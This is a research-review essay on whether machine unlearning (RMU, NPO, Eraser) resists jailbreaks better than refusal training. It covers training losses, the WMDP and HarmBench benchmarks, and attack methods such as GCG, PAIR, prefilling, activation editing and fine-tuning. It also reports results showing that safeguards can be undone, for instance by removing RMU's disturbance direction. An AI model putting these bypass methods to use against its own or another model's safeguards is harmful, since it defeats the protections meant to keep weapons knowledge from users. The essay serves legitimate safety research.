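# Whether unlearning resists prompt attacks better than refusal training

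## What refusal training and unlearning change in a model

Refusal training and unlearning are two ways of changing a language model after its main training so that it doesn't help with dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A model can pick up harmful information during its main training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) over trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that removing everything harmful from a collection that large is nearly impossible. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

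Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests through fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training. Unlearning also changes the model's weights, but it aims to make the model lose, or at least stop showing, what it had learned about a chosen subject. The difference matters because of jailbreaks, prompts that make a model give what its safeguard should withhold. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an unlearned model stays safe even after a jailbreak because it lacks the knowledge an attacker wants. Others have since disputed whether existing unlearning methods actually remove that knowledge.

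From about 2016, experts and policymakers saw unlearning as a way to honour the European Union's "right to be forgotten", under which a person can demand that a company delete their data (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). Its use as a defence against misuse came later. A company can delete a row from a database, but no comparable operation exists for a model, because its weights mix the influence of all its training data. The clean solution is to train a new model on the same data without the unwanted part. At present model sizes that usually costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper ways to get the same result. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the unwanted examples.

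### What each safeguard trains on

In refusal training, a developer collects harmful requests and pairs each with a refusal. For example, in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had another model write a refusal to each of 100 harmful requests. They added 1,000 ordinary conversations because a model trained only on refusals may start to decline harmless requests too, a side effect called over-refusal.

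Unlearning needs a forget set of text on the subject the model should lose, and a retain set of text on what it should keep. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from scientific papers and their cybersecurity one from passages on the code-sharing site GitHub. Neither forget set contains refusals. For the retain set they used general Wikipedia text. They had also gathered harmless biology and computing texts to use there, but found that unlearning worked better when the retain set was less similar to the forget set, because training on closely related text restored some of the unwanted knowledge. With the Wikipedia retain set, the model kept its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous knowledge.

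Unlearning and refusal training do not always use different data. Łucki and colleagues turned the same scientific papers into multiple-choice questions and used them for both methods, so that the two safeguards would cover the same subject. The forget set of Zhang, Yang and colleagues pairs each request with a harmful answer and a refusal. The main difference between the methods is the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

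### The four losses

The same notation works for all of them. A request is $x$ and an answer is $y$. The model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and a frozen copy from before the fine-tuning gives it probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The forget set, or the set of harmful requests, is $D_f$, the retain set is $D_r$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a set.

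Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals is plain imitation. In the form that Zhang, Yang and colleagues used, with $y_s$ for the refusal and $\alpha$ for the weight on safety relative to helpfulness, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_s)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones helpfully. No term in the training objective acts on the harmful answer itself, which becomes less likely only to the extent that the refusal takes probability from it.

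Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, works on pairs of answers instead. One answer is preferred, $y_w$, and one rejected, $y_l$. For safety training the refusal is the preferred answer and the harmful text the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

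Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from its frozen copy. Training on this loss makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Because $\beta$ multiplies the gap between the two answers, a model trained with $\beta = 0.1$ needs a gap ten times as wide on the logarithmic scale as one trained with $\beta = 1$ to reach the same loss.

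Negative preference optimization (NPO) is what remains of DPO when the preferred answer drops out. With $y$ now standing for the unwanted answer, Zhang, Lin and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the unwanted answer less likely without training the model towards any particular replacement. It improves on gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject. NPO's push weakens as the answer becomes less likely. Its strength relative to gradient ascent is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's present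 probability divided by its original one. With $\beta = 1$, this starts at 1, drops to about 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was originally, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Even so, when Łucki and colleagues tried plain NPO on hazardous biology, the model's general ability collapsed. They added a retain term like the second half of the SFT loss, and they compare this combination with other methods.

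RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the method of Li and colleagues, first published as CUT, leaves answers out of account altogether. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute for each token and pass on to the next layer. Let $M_\theta(t)$ be the activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model in training, and $M_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)$ those of the frozen copy. Then

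$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\left\|M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\left\|M_\theta(t) - M_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1 and points in a random direction that stays fixed during training. The number $c$ sets how large the activations should become, $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the lengths of the two texts in tokens, and $\alpha$ sets how much retaining counts relative to forgetting. The forget term pushes the activations on hazardous text toward the random direction and, when $c$ is large, makes them larger, while the retain term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. Later layers then receive activations from hazardous text that they cannot process. Training changes only the chosen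 layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B, a small open model used in many of these experiments, that means 3 of 32 layers change and the other 29 keep their original weights. We cannot tell from the loss whether the hazardous knowledge was stored in those three layers or remains intact in later ones.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured how such losses affect a harmful answer by computing its perplexity, which is 1 for a text the model predicts with certainty and rises as the text becomes less likely. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the harmful answers had a perplexity of 1.80 without any defence, 1.82 after SFT and about 31,000 after RMU. SFT evidently left the body of a harmful answer as predictable as before, which fits the idea that it mostly changes how a reply begins. After DPO, perplexity ranged from 2.7 with a large $\beta$ to more than a million with a small one, so Zhang,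 Yang and colleagues count small-$\beta$ DPO as an unlearning method. Łucki and colleagues follow the more usual practice of treating DPO toward refusals as refusal training, but the two families are clearly less distinct than their names suggest. A high perplexity shows that one particular wording has become unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model no longer has the facts.

### Removal and suppression

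Suppose a bakery has published its recipe for plum cake. One model was trained on the recipe, and its developer later trained it to reply that it cannot share the recipe. A second model was never trained on the recipe. Neither model will give the recipe to someone who simply asks for it. The developer has suppressed the knowledge in the first model, which means it is still in the weights but the model does not normally express it. A cleverly worded request might still get the model to reproduce the recipe. Removal aims for the state of the second model, where the knowledge is not in the weights and no input can bring it out.

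The example is a little too simple, however, because the second model has presumably read hundreds of other cake recipes and may work out something close to the bakery's if someone asks for a plum cake. Bogen and colleagues raise this objection to treating the retrained model as a "gold standard". Retraining removes the influence of particular documents, but it doesn't guarantee what the model will output, because these models generalize beyond what they read. It also can't target an open-ended idea such as how to make a toxic molecule, which no single document contains.

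Refusal training aims only to suppress knowledge. Unlearning usually aims to remove it, but the term covers any change to the weights after which the model no longer shows the knowledge, even if the knowledge is still there. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, notes that true removal often requires changing all of a model's weights, which is hard to do at scale and may damage the model, and that complete removal is hard to guarantee. It therefore has a separate class for methods meant only to suppress knowledge, whether at the input, in the activations or at the output.

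Since nobody can read the facts directly off the weights, researchers test unlearning by trying to extract the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues propose a strict rule, under which unlearning has failed if even one method recovers significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or by changing them with data that has little or nothing to do with the unlearned subject. This rule can show that unlearning failed but not that it succeeded, since a failed attack may mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the attacker did not try hard enough.

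### Prompt attacks and the access they need

A prompt attack leaves the weights alone and works through the input. The kinds differ mainly in what the attacker must have.

Attacks with fixed, hand-written prompts require the least access to the model. Someone finds wording that works on one model, and others paste their own requests into it. The attacker needs only ordinary use of a chatbot and doesn't have to see how the model responds before choosing a prompt. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used ten such prompts in their tests.

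An attacker can also use another language model to read the target's replies and rewrite the prompt until a version works. PAIR is the best-known method of this type. It still requires only the ability to send prompts and read answers, but it sends many prompts, and a provider might notice the traffic.

Optimizing a prompt with gradients takes far more access, because the attacker needs the model's weights to compute them. A gradient measures how a small change in the input would alter the model's output. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its answer with a chosen compliant opening. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported that finding one such string for a model with 7 billion weights took about 20 minutes on a data-centre chip. In a transfer attack, an attacker without the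 weights of a closed model computes strings on an open model and tries them on the closed one.

In human-led conversations, a person reads each reply and decides what to ask next, possibly over many turns. This too requires only chat access, and is limited by the person's skill and time. Mazeika and colleagues built their benchmark partly because testing by hand scales poorly.

Prefilling is harder to place in this order. The attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which requires access to the weights or an interface that allows prefilling.

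No single kind of attack is enough to test a defence. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences, and found that every attack did badly against at least one model and that no model did well against all the attacks. The word "adaptive" is also used in two senses. Zhang, Yang and colleagues apply it to GCG and PAIR because both search against the model being attacked. In the stricter sense, an attack is adaptive only if someone has redesigned it for the particular safeguard. Standard GCG optimises for the same objective whether the model refuses or has had its activations scrambled, so it is not adaptive against RMU in this sense.

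Two other techniques often appear in the same tables but are not prompt attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) describes them as attacks on a model's activations while it runs, and attacks on its weights through fine-tuning on a small number of examples. A user of a closed chatbot can normally do neither, but both techniques can help show whether information was suppressed rather than removed. If editing the activations brings back correct answers, the information must already have been in the weights, because the edit does not change them. Fine-tuning is more ambiguous, because a model that trains on hazardous text may simply learn the information again. Łucki and colleagues addressed this problem by also fine-tuning on unrelated material, from which the model could hardly have learned the answers.

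### Two ways of scoring

Most tests of refusal report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. HarmBench, the benchmark of Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 harmful behaviors, 200 of them "standard" ones that consist of a short request without further context. For a behavior $y$, an attack $g$ produces test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The target model $f$ replies to each with up to $T$ tokens, and a classifier $c$, itself a fine-tuned language model, returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise:

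$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\left(f_T(x_i),\,y\right).$$

The classifier counts any clear attempt as a success, even one with mistakes, so faulty code still counts if the request was for malicious code. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to measure a model's safeguards separately from its competence. As a result, a model that has lost the relevant facts through unlearning but writes out a wrong procedure scores as badly as one that writes out the right one. Only one of HarmBench's seven subject categories covers chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Others, such as harassment and misinformation, require little knowledge that unlearning could remove.

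ASR also depends on the evaluator. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 replies that GCG had drawn from two Llama models. The success rates for the two models were 4.2% and 5.0% according to human labels, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes in the human labels and added 6 of its own. It still agreed with the human labels on 97% of the replies, so a classifier can be highly accurate overall and miss many successes when successes are rare. Its misses on one of the models, mostly replies to requests for fake news or fake reviews, made that model look safer than the other, although the human labels showed little difference. Those labels came from a single annotator, so they are only a reference point. The evaluators agreed much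 more on larger gaps, and all eight rated an attack on the models' activations at least 58 points above GCG. A difference of a few points between two safeguards is therefore weak evidence, particularly across papers with different evaluators.

Tests of unlearning more often use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of Li and colleagues. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), an unlearning study that uses the benchmark, lists 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to weapons work, such as precursors and components, because a public test of the most dangerous facts would be a hazard. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The tester records whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, even if the model would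 have refused in a written reply.

ASR therefore measures what a model writes, while WMDP accuracy measures how often it assigns the highest probability to the correct option. A model can have a low ASR and high accuracy if it refuses every question in writing but still ranks the correct option first. The reverse can happen if it complies with every request but gets the content wrong.

Low accuracy on WMDP does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge. On the biology questions, Łucki and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% before any safeguard, 29.9% after RMU and 29.5% after NPO. DPO, their refusal-training baseline, lowered the score to 27.9%, but its training data had listed the correct option as the rejected answer, so the model had learned to rank it low. The forget texts also seem to miss much of what WMDP tests. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any longer word from each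 correct answer appears anywhere in those texts. It found a match for only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions and for 92.9% of biology questions, though many of the biology matches were coincidental. A method that perfectly erased the forget texts might therefore still leave accuracy well above the 25% expected from guessing, because the model could have learned the other material elsewhere.

Because a safeguard's accuracy before an attack says so little, what matters is how much of the loss an attack can undo. The recovered share expresses this as a fraction:

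$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack} - \text{accuracy with safeguard}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy with safeguard}}.$$

A recovered share of 0 means the attack regained none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means it restored the original score. For example, Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's biology accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9% with a version of GCG adapted for unlearned models. The recovered share is $(53.9 - 29.9)/(64.4 - 29.9)$, or about 70%. The share can slightly exceed 1 when an attacked model outperforms the original. It also becomes erratic when the safeguard lowered accuracy only slightly. RMU lowered accuracy by only 14.9 points on the cybersecurity questions, against 34.5 on biology, so each point an attack regains there adds nearly 7 percentage points to the recovered share instead of about 3.

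## The case that removed knowledge cannot be jailbroken

A developer who relies on refusal training has to make the refusal hold against every prompt an attacker might try, while the attacker needs only one that works. If the model did not have the knowledge, the wording of the prompt would no longer matter. The case that Li and colleagues make for unlearning rests on this point and has four premises:

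1. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights.
2. An attacker therefore only has to defeat the refusal, and known attacks can do that.
3. A model without the knowledge has nothing to give, even when a jailbreak makes it comply.
4. Unlearning, or at least a good method such as RMU, leaves a model without the knowledge.

The claim that a model cannot reveal knowledge it does not have follows from what removal means, so no test of a particular model could refute it. How much the claim covers is less certain, because a model may still infer missing facts, and an attacker can supply some of them in the prompt. A model that reasons well will presumably infer more of the missing facts.

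The other premises are empirical. Jailbreaks get correct, detailed answers from models that normally refuse, which is good evidence that refusal training leaves knowledge in place. Unlearning makes jailbreaks certain to fail only if it removes the knowledge, and whether it does has to be established separately for each method, and perhaps for each model and subject.

Li and colleagues have in mind a company that keeps its weights private and sells access to the model. Some of these companies let customers fine-tune a model through an interface, which a customer could use to add hazardous information. Filtering the original training data would not prevent this, but the company could remove the information by applying unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before putting the model into service. Unlearning could therefore protect such a company's model against harmful fine-tuning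 as well as jailbreaks.

### Many prompts, similar answers

Another argument for unlearning is that an attacker can disguise a request for bomb-making instructions in countless ways, but the instructions themselves will be much the same. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) warn in *Eraser* that if a defence leaves harmful knowledge in a model, a better disguise will eventually bring it out, so defenders will have to keep responding to new attacks indefinitely. They expected answers to the same question to be similar enough that a model that forgets one would lose others too.

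Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Safe Unlearning*, the first version of *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, and offer some evidence from comparing the activations a model computes for different texts. Plain harmful questions formed one cluster, which helps explain why a model trained to refuse some of them also refuses others. Jailbreak prompts moved the same questions into new clusters that ordinary refusal training had not covered. Harmful answers to different questions clustered together, and training against a few of them also made others less likely. This training used only 20 harmful questions and no jailbreak prompts, and it cut the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, from 82.6% to 7.7%.

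This is a good reason to train against the harmful answer, but it would hold even if the training removed no knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that harmless stock phrases such as "Here's a plan" also became unlikely in replies to harmful requests, while similar openings remained likely in replies to harmless ones. The model can evidently still produce these phrases but has stopped using them when the request is harmful, which is closer to suppression than to removal.

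The strength of the argument also depends on the kind of harm. In the later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues contrast building a pipe bomb, where the steps are fairly fixed, with writing a persuasive article that falsely plays down the death toll of a genocide. There are too many ways to write the article for any forget set to cover. They found similar trouble with bias and hate speech, where the harm often doesn't lie in any particular fact, and with requests that are acceptable only for some purposes. The argument from similar answers is therefore strongest for the weapons knowledge that WMDP approximates.

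### Eraser against refusal training

Lu and colleagues tested their idea on Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model that had already gone through refusal training. They took 520 harmful requests from a public collection called AdvBench and had a different model, one without safeguards, write the answers to unlearn. The training never used the target model's own harmful answers, so it could work only if the two models' answers were alike. They also put random text before and after each request, to imitate the way a jailbreak buries it. The loss is

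$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Eraser}} = \max(0,\ \gamma + \mathcal{L}_f) + \mathcal{L}_h + \mathcal{L}_r.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the log-probability of the harmful answers, which is negative and falls as they become less likely. Training lowers it until it reaches $-\gamma$. Lu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2 because larger values damaged the model's general ability. The term $\mathcal{L}_h$ preserves the model's replies to harmless questions about things mentioned in the harmful answers. Lu and colleagues added it after a model that had unlearned bomb-making could no longer list the ordinary uses of a chemical found in fertilizer and preserved food. The term $\mathcal{L}_r$ preserves the model's original refusals, so Eraser does not test unlearning alone.

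For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model to refuse. They ran three attacks on it, collected the prompts that had worked and trained the model to decline them. The attacks were a popular hand-written prompt, GCG, and AutoDAN, which uses the model's weights to search for a whole prompt. They kept a fourth attack out of this training, in which another language model rewrites each request as an attempt at persuasion. They also tried an older unlearning method with the same harmful answers. The ASR on the 520 requests, in percent, was:

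| Safeguard | Hand-written prompt | AutoDAN | GCG | Persuasive rewriting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 19.6 | 24.6 | 40.6 | 67.3 |
| Further refusal training | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 13.7 |
| Older unlearning method | 30.0 | 32.3 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Eraser | 0.6 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 8.8 |

The refusal-trained model did about as well as Eraser on the attacks it was trained on. Eraser did better on the persuasive rewriting, which was new to both, with about 46 successful attacks compared with 71 for the refusal-trained model. The gap was wider on 417 new requests about the same topics, where the ASR for this attack was 8.2% for Eraser and 18.0% for refusal training. This fits the argument that defending at the answer generalizes better to new disguises, although the evidence comes from a single unseen attack. The older unlearning method made the model more vulnerable to two of the attacks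 than it was before, so unlearning harmful answers is not enough by itself.

Eraser also preserved the model's general abilities better. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 63.6% originally, 63.8% after Eraser and 61.3% after the further refusal training, which also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Lu and colleagues then ran a control in which they replaced the harmful answers with random tokens. When they trained with the forget term alone, the ASR for the hand-written prompt still fell from 19.6% to 5.4%, and general accuracy fell by about two points. A model can therefore become harder to jailbreak because it has become worse at following instructions. With all three terms, general accuracy recovered and the ASR returned to 19.0%, compared with 0.6% for Eraser trained on real harmful answers. So the content of the forget set does matter, at least for that prompt.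 But the control does not show whether the knowledge was gone. In a printed example, the Eraser model responds to a jailbreak about insider trading by refusing and explaining that insider trading is illegal. A model that had only suppressed the knowledge might respond the same way.

### The first tests of RMU

Li and colleagues looked more directly for the knowledge. Their first release had 4,157 questions and used CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text toward those of a novice. They later found that CUT worked by making the activations larger and that the direction hardly mattered. They replaced it with the simpler RMU. Unless stated otherwise, the figures here come from the later conference version.

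Three open models were tested before and after RMU was applied, with accuracy measured in percent. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Guessing scores 25%, so the models kept 11% to 21% of their original margin over guessing. This was a large advance at the time, as three older unlearning methods left Zephyr-7B with 43.8% to 59.5% on biology and lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the harm to the model's general ability, and Zephyr-7B's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%.

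They also tested the model on 122 biology questions that they had kept out of the public benchmark as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU, so the effect extended to more dangerous material than the benchmark contains.

Li and colleagues next used linear probes to check whether the model still held the knowledge despite its low scores. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations, in this case which of the four options is correct. They trained probes at every layer on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, and accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. They concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

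The test does not fully support that conclusion. RMU scrambles the activations that reach the later layers, so a probe there would probably fail even if those layers' weights still held the knowledge.

Li and colleagues tested only one prompt attack, GCG, on Yi-34B with two prompts. They took one question from biology and one from cybersecurity, removed the answer options, and reworded the questions until the original model refused them. GCG then got the original model to answer both in fewer than 50 optimization steps. Against the RMU model, it ran for 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a data-centre chip, and produced only gibberish.

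Li and colleagues called this experiment qualitative, and two prompts on one model could hardly support a stronger claim. The gibberish suggests that the model breaks down on the topic, because a model that had never read about a subject would normally write something fluent but wrong. GCG may have failed because its search broke down too. Li and colleagues did not redesign the attack for RMU or try hand-written jailbreaks, attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt, or human-led conversations. Their WMDP scores come from plainly worded questions with no attack.

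Li and colleagues acknowledged some of these weaknesses. Because RMU changes only three layers, they wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". To investigate, they used the first release of the benchmark and method, and fine-tuned an unlearned version of Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made, on the cybersecurity forget set. The unlearned model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions recovered. It may have relearned the material from the forget set, so the recovery doesn't settle whether RMU had removed it. The result does show that RMU cannot protect a model whose weights are public, and they accept that anyone with the weights could easily restore the information.

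They reply that this is outside the threat they set out to address, because a company with private weights can always unlearn after the last round of fine-tuning. This is a reasonable answer to the fine-tuning result, but it doesn't help if RMU only hides the knowledge. The deployed model would then still contain it, and a customer might reach it with a prompt alone.

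## The case that unlearning hides knowledge much as refusal does

Łucki and colleagues argue that the unlearning methods RMU and NPO only suppress knowledge, much as refusal training does. Under their strict rule, recovering significant accuracy once is enough to show this, as long as the tester leaves the model's weights unchanged or changes them using only unrelated data.

Both halves of the rule ensure that the tester did not teach the model the answers. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which no strategy, including fine-tuning, should recover the information. No model could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because even a model that had never read about a subject could learn it by being fine-tuned on a textbook.

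Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, reversed unlearning with small sets of text that were sometimes only loosely related to what the model should have forgotten. In one case, they trained an unlearned model on public medical articles, and it began to give harmful output again. Medical articles overlap more with hazardous biology than random text does, so this case is weaker evidence that the model had kept the knowledge.

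The rule tests the claim that unlearning removes knowledge, but it has limits as a test of safeguards. It doesn't define "significant" or account for how hard the knowledge was to recover. A safeguard that a chat user could defeat in a minute would fail, and so would one that only a specialist with access to the model's weights could defeat. Refusal training also fails the test, so the rule cannot rank it against unlearning.

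### Clearing the disturbance that RMU adds

In *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) searched the RMU version of Zephyr-7B for the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Their post is an informal note on a few days' work, but the experiment is simple and they published the code.

They ran the original model and the RMU model on the same hazardous prompts and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. From the eighth layer on, where RMU's training had applied its loss, the two sets differed sharply and the RMU model's activations were much larger. RMU seemed to be adding a large, meaningless vector whenever the subject was hazardous and doing very little otherwise. Arditi and Chughtai estimated the direction of that vector from the average difference between the two models and then removed it from the activations as the RMU model ran. If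 $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\mathrm{RMU}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the average activations of the two models, and $\mathbf{h}$ is any activation in the RMU model, the edit is

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\mathrm{RMU}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\left\|\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\mathrm{RMU}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\mathrm{ref}}\right\|_2}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}})\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}.$$

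The second equation removes the activation's component along $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Arditi and Chughtai estimated one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, and removed both at once.

The edited model wrote coherent text on hazardous subjects again. It also recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy on the WMDP biology questions (roughly 24 percentage points) and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions (roughly 7 points). Two directions cannot encode the answers to some 3,000 questions, so the recovered knowledge must have been in the RMU model's weights.

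Part of the loss remained. On one virology question, the original model gave the right fact, the RMU model produced almost nothing but line breaks, and the edited model stated fluently that no such fact was known. Arditi and Chughtai therefore concluded that RMU has a shallow part, the disturbance, and a deeper part that persists after the disturbance is gone. They suspected that RMU had turned neurons that once contributed to answers into sources of the disturbance, which would destroy the neurons' original contribution, but their first checks were inconclusive. The deeper part may have been smaller than it looked, at least in biology, because Łucki and colleagues later restored the full original score by removing a separate direction at each layer.

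### Whether the test is fair to RMU

A chatbot user could not do any of this. Arditi and Chughtai edited activations and needed the original model to find the directions. Łucki and colleagues also assume full access to the model. They acknowledge that RMU's designers assumed only black-box access, in which an attacker sees the model's inputs and outputs.

One of RMU's authors made a similar point in a comment under the post. Their paper had mostly considered attackers who fine-tune a model through a company's interface, so it had examined only probes and GCG. The author welcomed tests against a broader set of attackers. A later comment added that the paper had acknowledged RMU's weakness against people with access to the model's weights.

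The same author was no longer sure that RMU should count as unlearning rather than a robust kind of refusal, and suggested in a comment that "circuit breaking" might be a better description. Circuit breaking is training that diverts a model's internal state when the model starts to produce harmful content. Its developers had built on RMU to cover a wider range of harms.

This is a good defense of RMU as a product, because if attackers can only send prompts, a successful edit to the activations doesn't show that the safeguard has failed. It is a weaker defense of the original argument for unlearning, because Li and colleagues wrote that a primary motivation for unlearning was to make knowledge irrecoverable, even under optimization pressure. If the knowledge is still in the model, RMU may still make it hard to jailbreak, but the developers have to show this for each attack, as they would for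 refusal training.

The reply to the RMU author distinguished the two approaches by comparing refusal to a classifier in front of the model. On this view, a jailbreak makes the classifier err, and the attacker can then use the model's full ability. Unlearning and circuit breaking are supposed to interfere with the ability itself, so that getting past the classifier gains the attacker nothing.

The post's own account of RMU makes this distinction hard to maintain. RMU adds its disturbance only in hazardous contexts, so the model must somehow detect them, and a prompt that prevents the detection should also prevent the disturbance. RMU may still be harder to bypass than refusal training. A refusal depends on whether a request seems harmful, which an attacker can change by inventing an innocent purpose. RMU's disturbance depends on the subject, which is still virology whatever reason the user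 gives, and it can recur as the model writes its answer. This advantage would come from a better trigger, since the knowledge would still be in the model.

### Retraining on some of the facts

Editing activations requires a guess about how a method hides knowledge. In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published a test that needs no such guess. They took facts that a model should have forgotten and split them into two parts, chosen so that knowing the first would not help anyone infer the second. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on the first part and tested it on the second. The fine-tuning should get the model to try to answer, but if unlearning has removed the facts, accuracy on the second part should stay low.

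Accuracy on the second part rose to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On three sets of facts that models had learned in their main training, including WMDP questions and the years in which events took place, no unlearning method came close to halving the accuracy that retraining could reach. This held even when Deeb and Roger applied unlearning strongly enough to start damaging the model. They judged the methods to be much closer to refusal training than to removing information.

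A fourth set of facts, random birthdays of invented people, gave the opposite result. Deeb and Roger had taught these facts to a model by fine-tuning, and at first they also seemed to survive unlearning. A reviewer's question then led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names mistakenly appeared in the data with more than one birthday. After they corrected this, retraining no longer brought the forgotten birthdays back, so unlearning had apparently removed them. The corrected result makes the test more credible because it shows that retraining doesn't revive facts automatically. It also casts doubt on studies that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them, since facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be much easier to remove than facts learned in the main training.

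Deeb and Roger also taught the birthdays to one group of layers and applied unlearning to other layers. Retraining then recovered the facts, so unlearning in some layers can suppress knowledge stored in others. This is relevant to RMU, which changes only a few layers.

Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, dispute how much such tests can establish. They found that some evaluations teach the model substantial new information, which testers may mistake for recovered knowledge. This is a serious problem for any test that trains the model on the forget set itself, as Li and colleagues did. Deeb and Roger's design largely avoids the problem if the two parts of each set are independent. Independence is more plausible for questions about when unrelated events happened than for questions about a single branch of biology.

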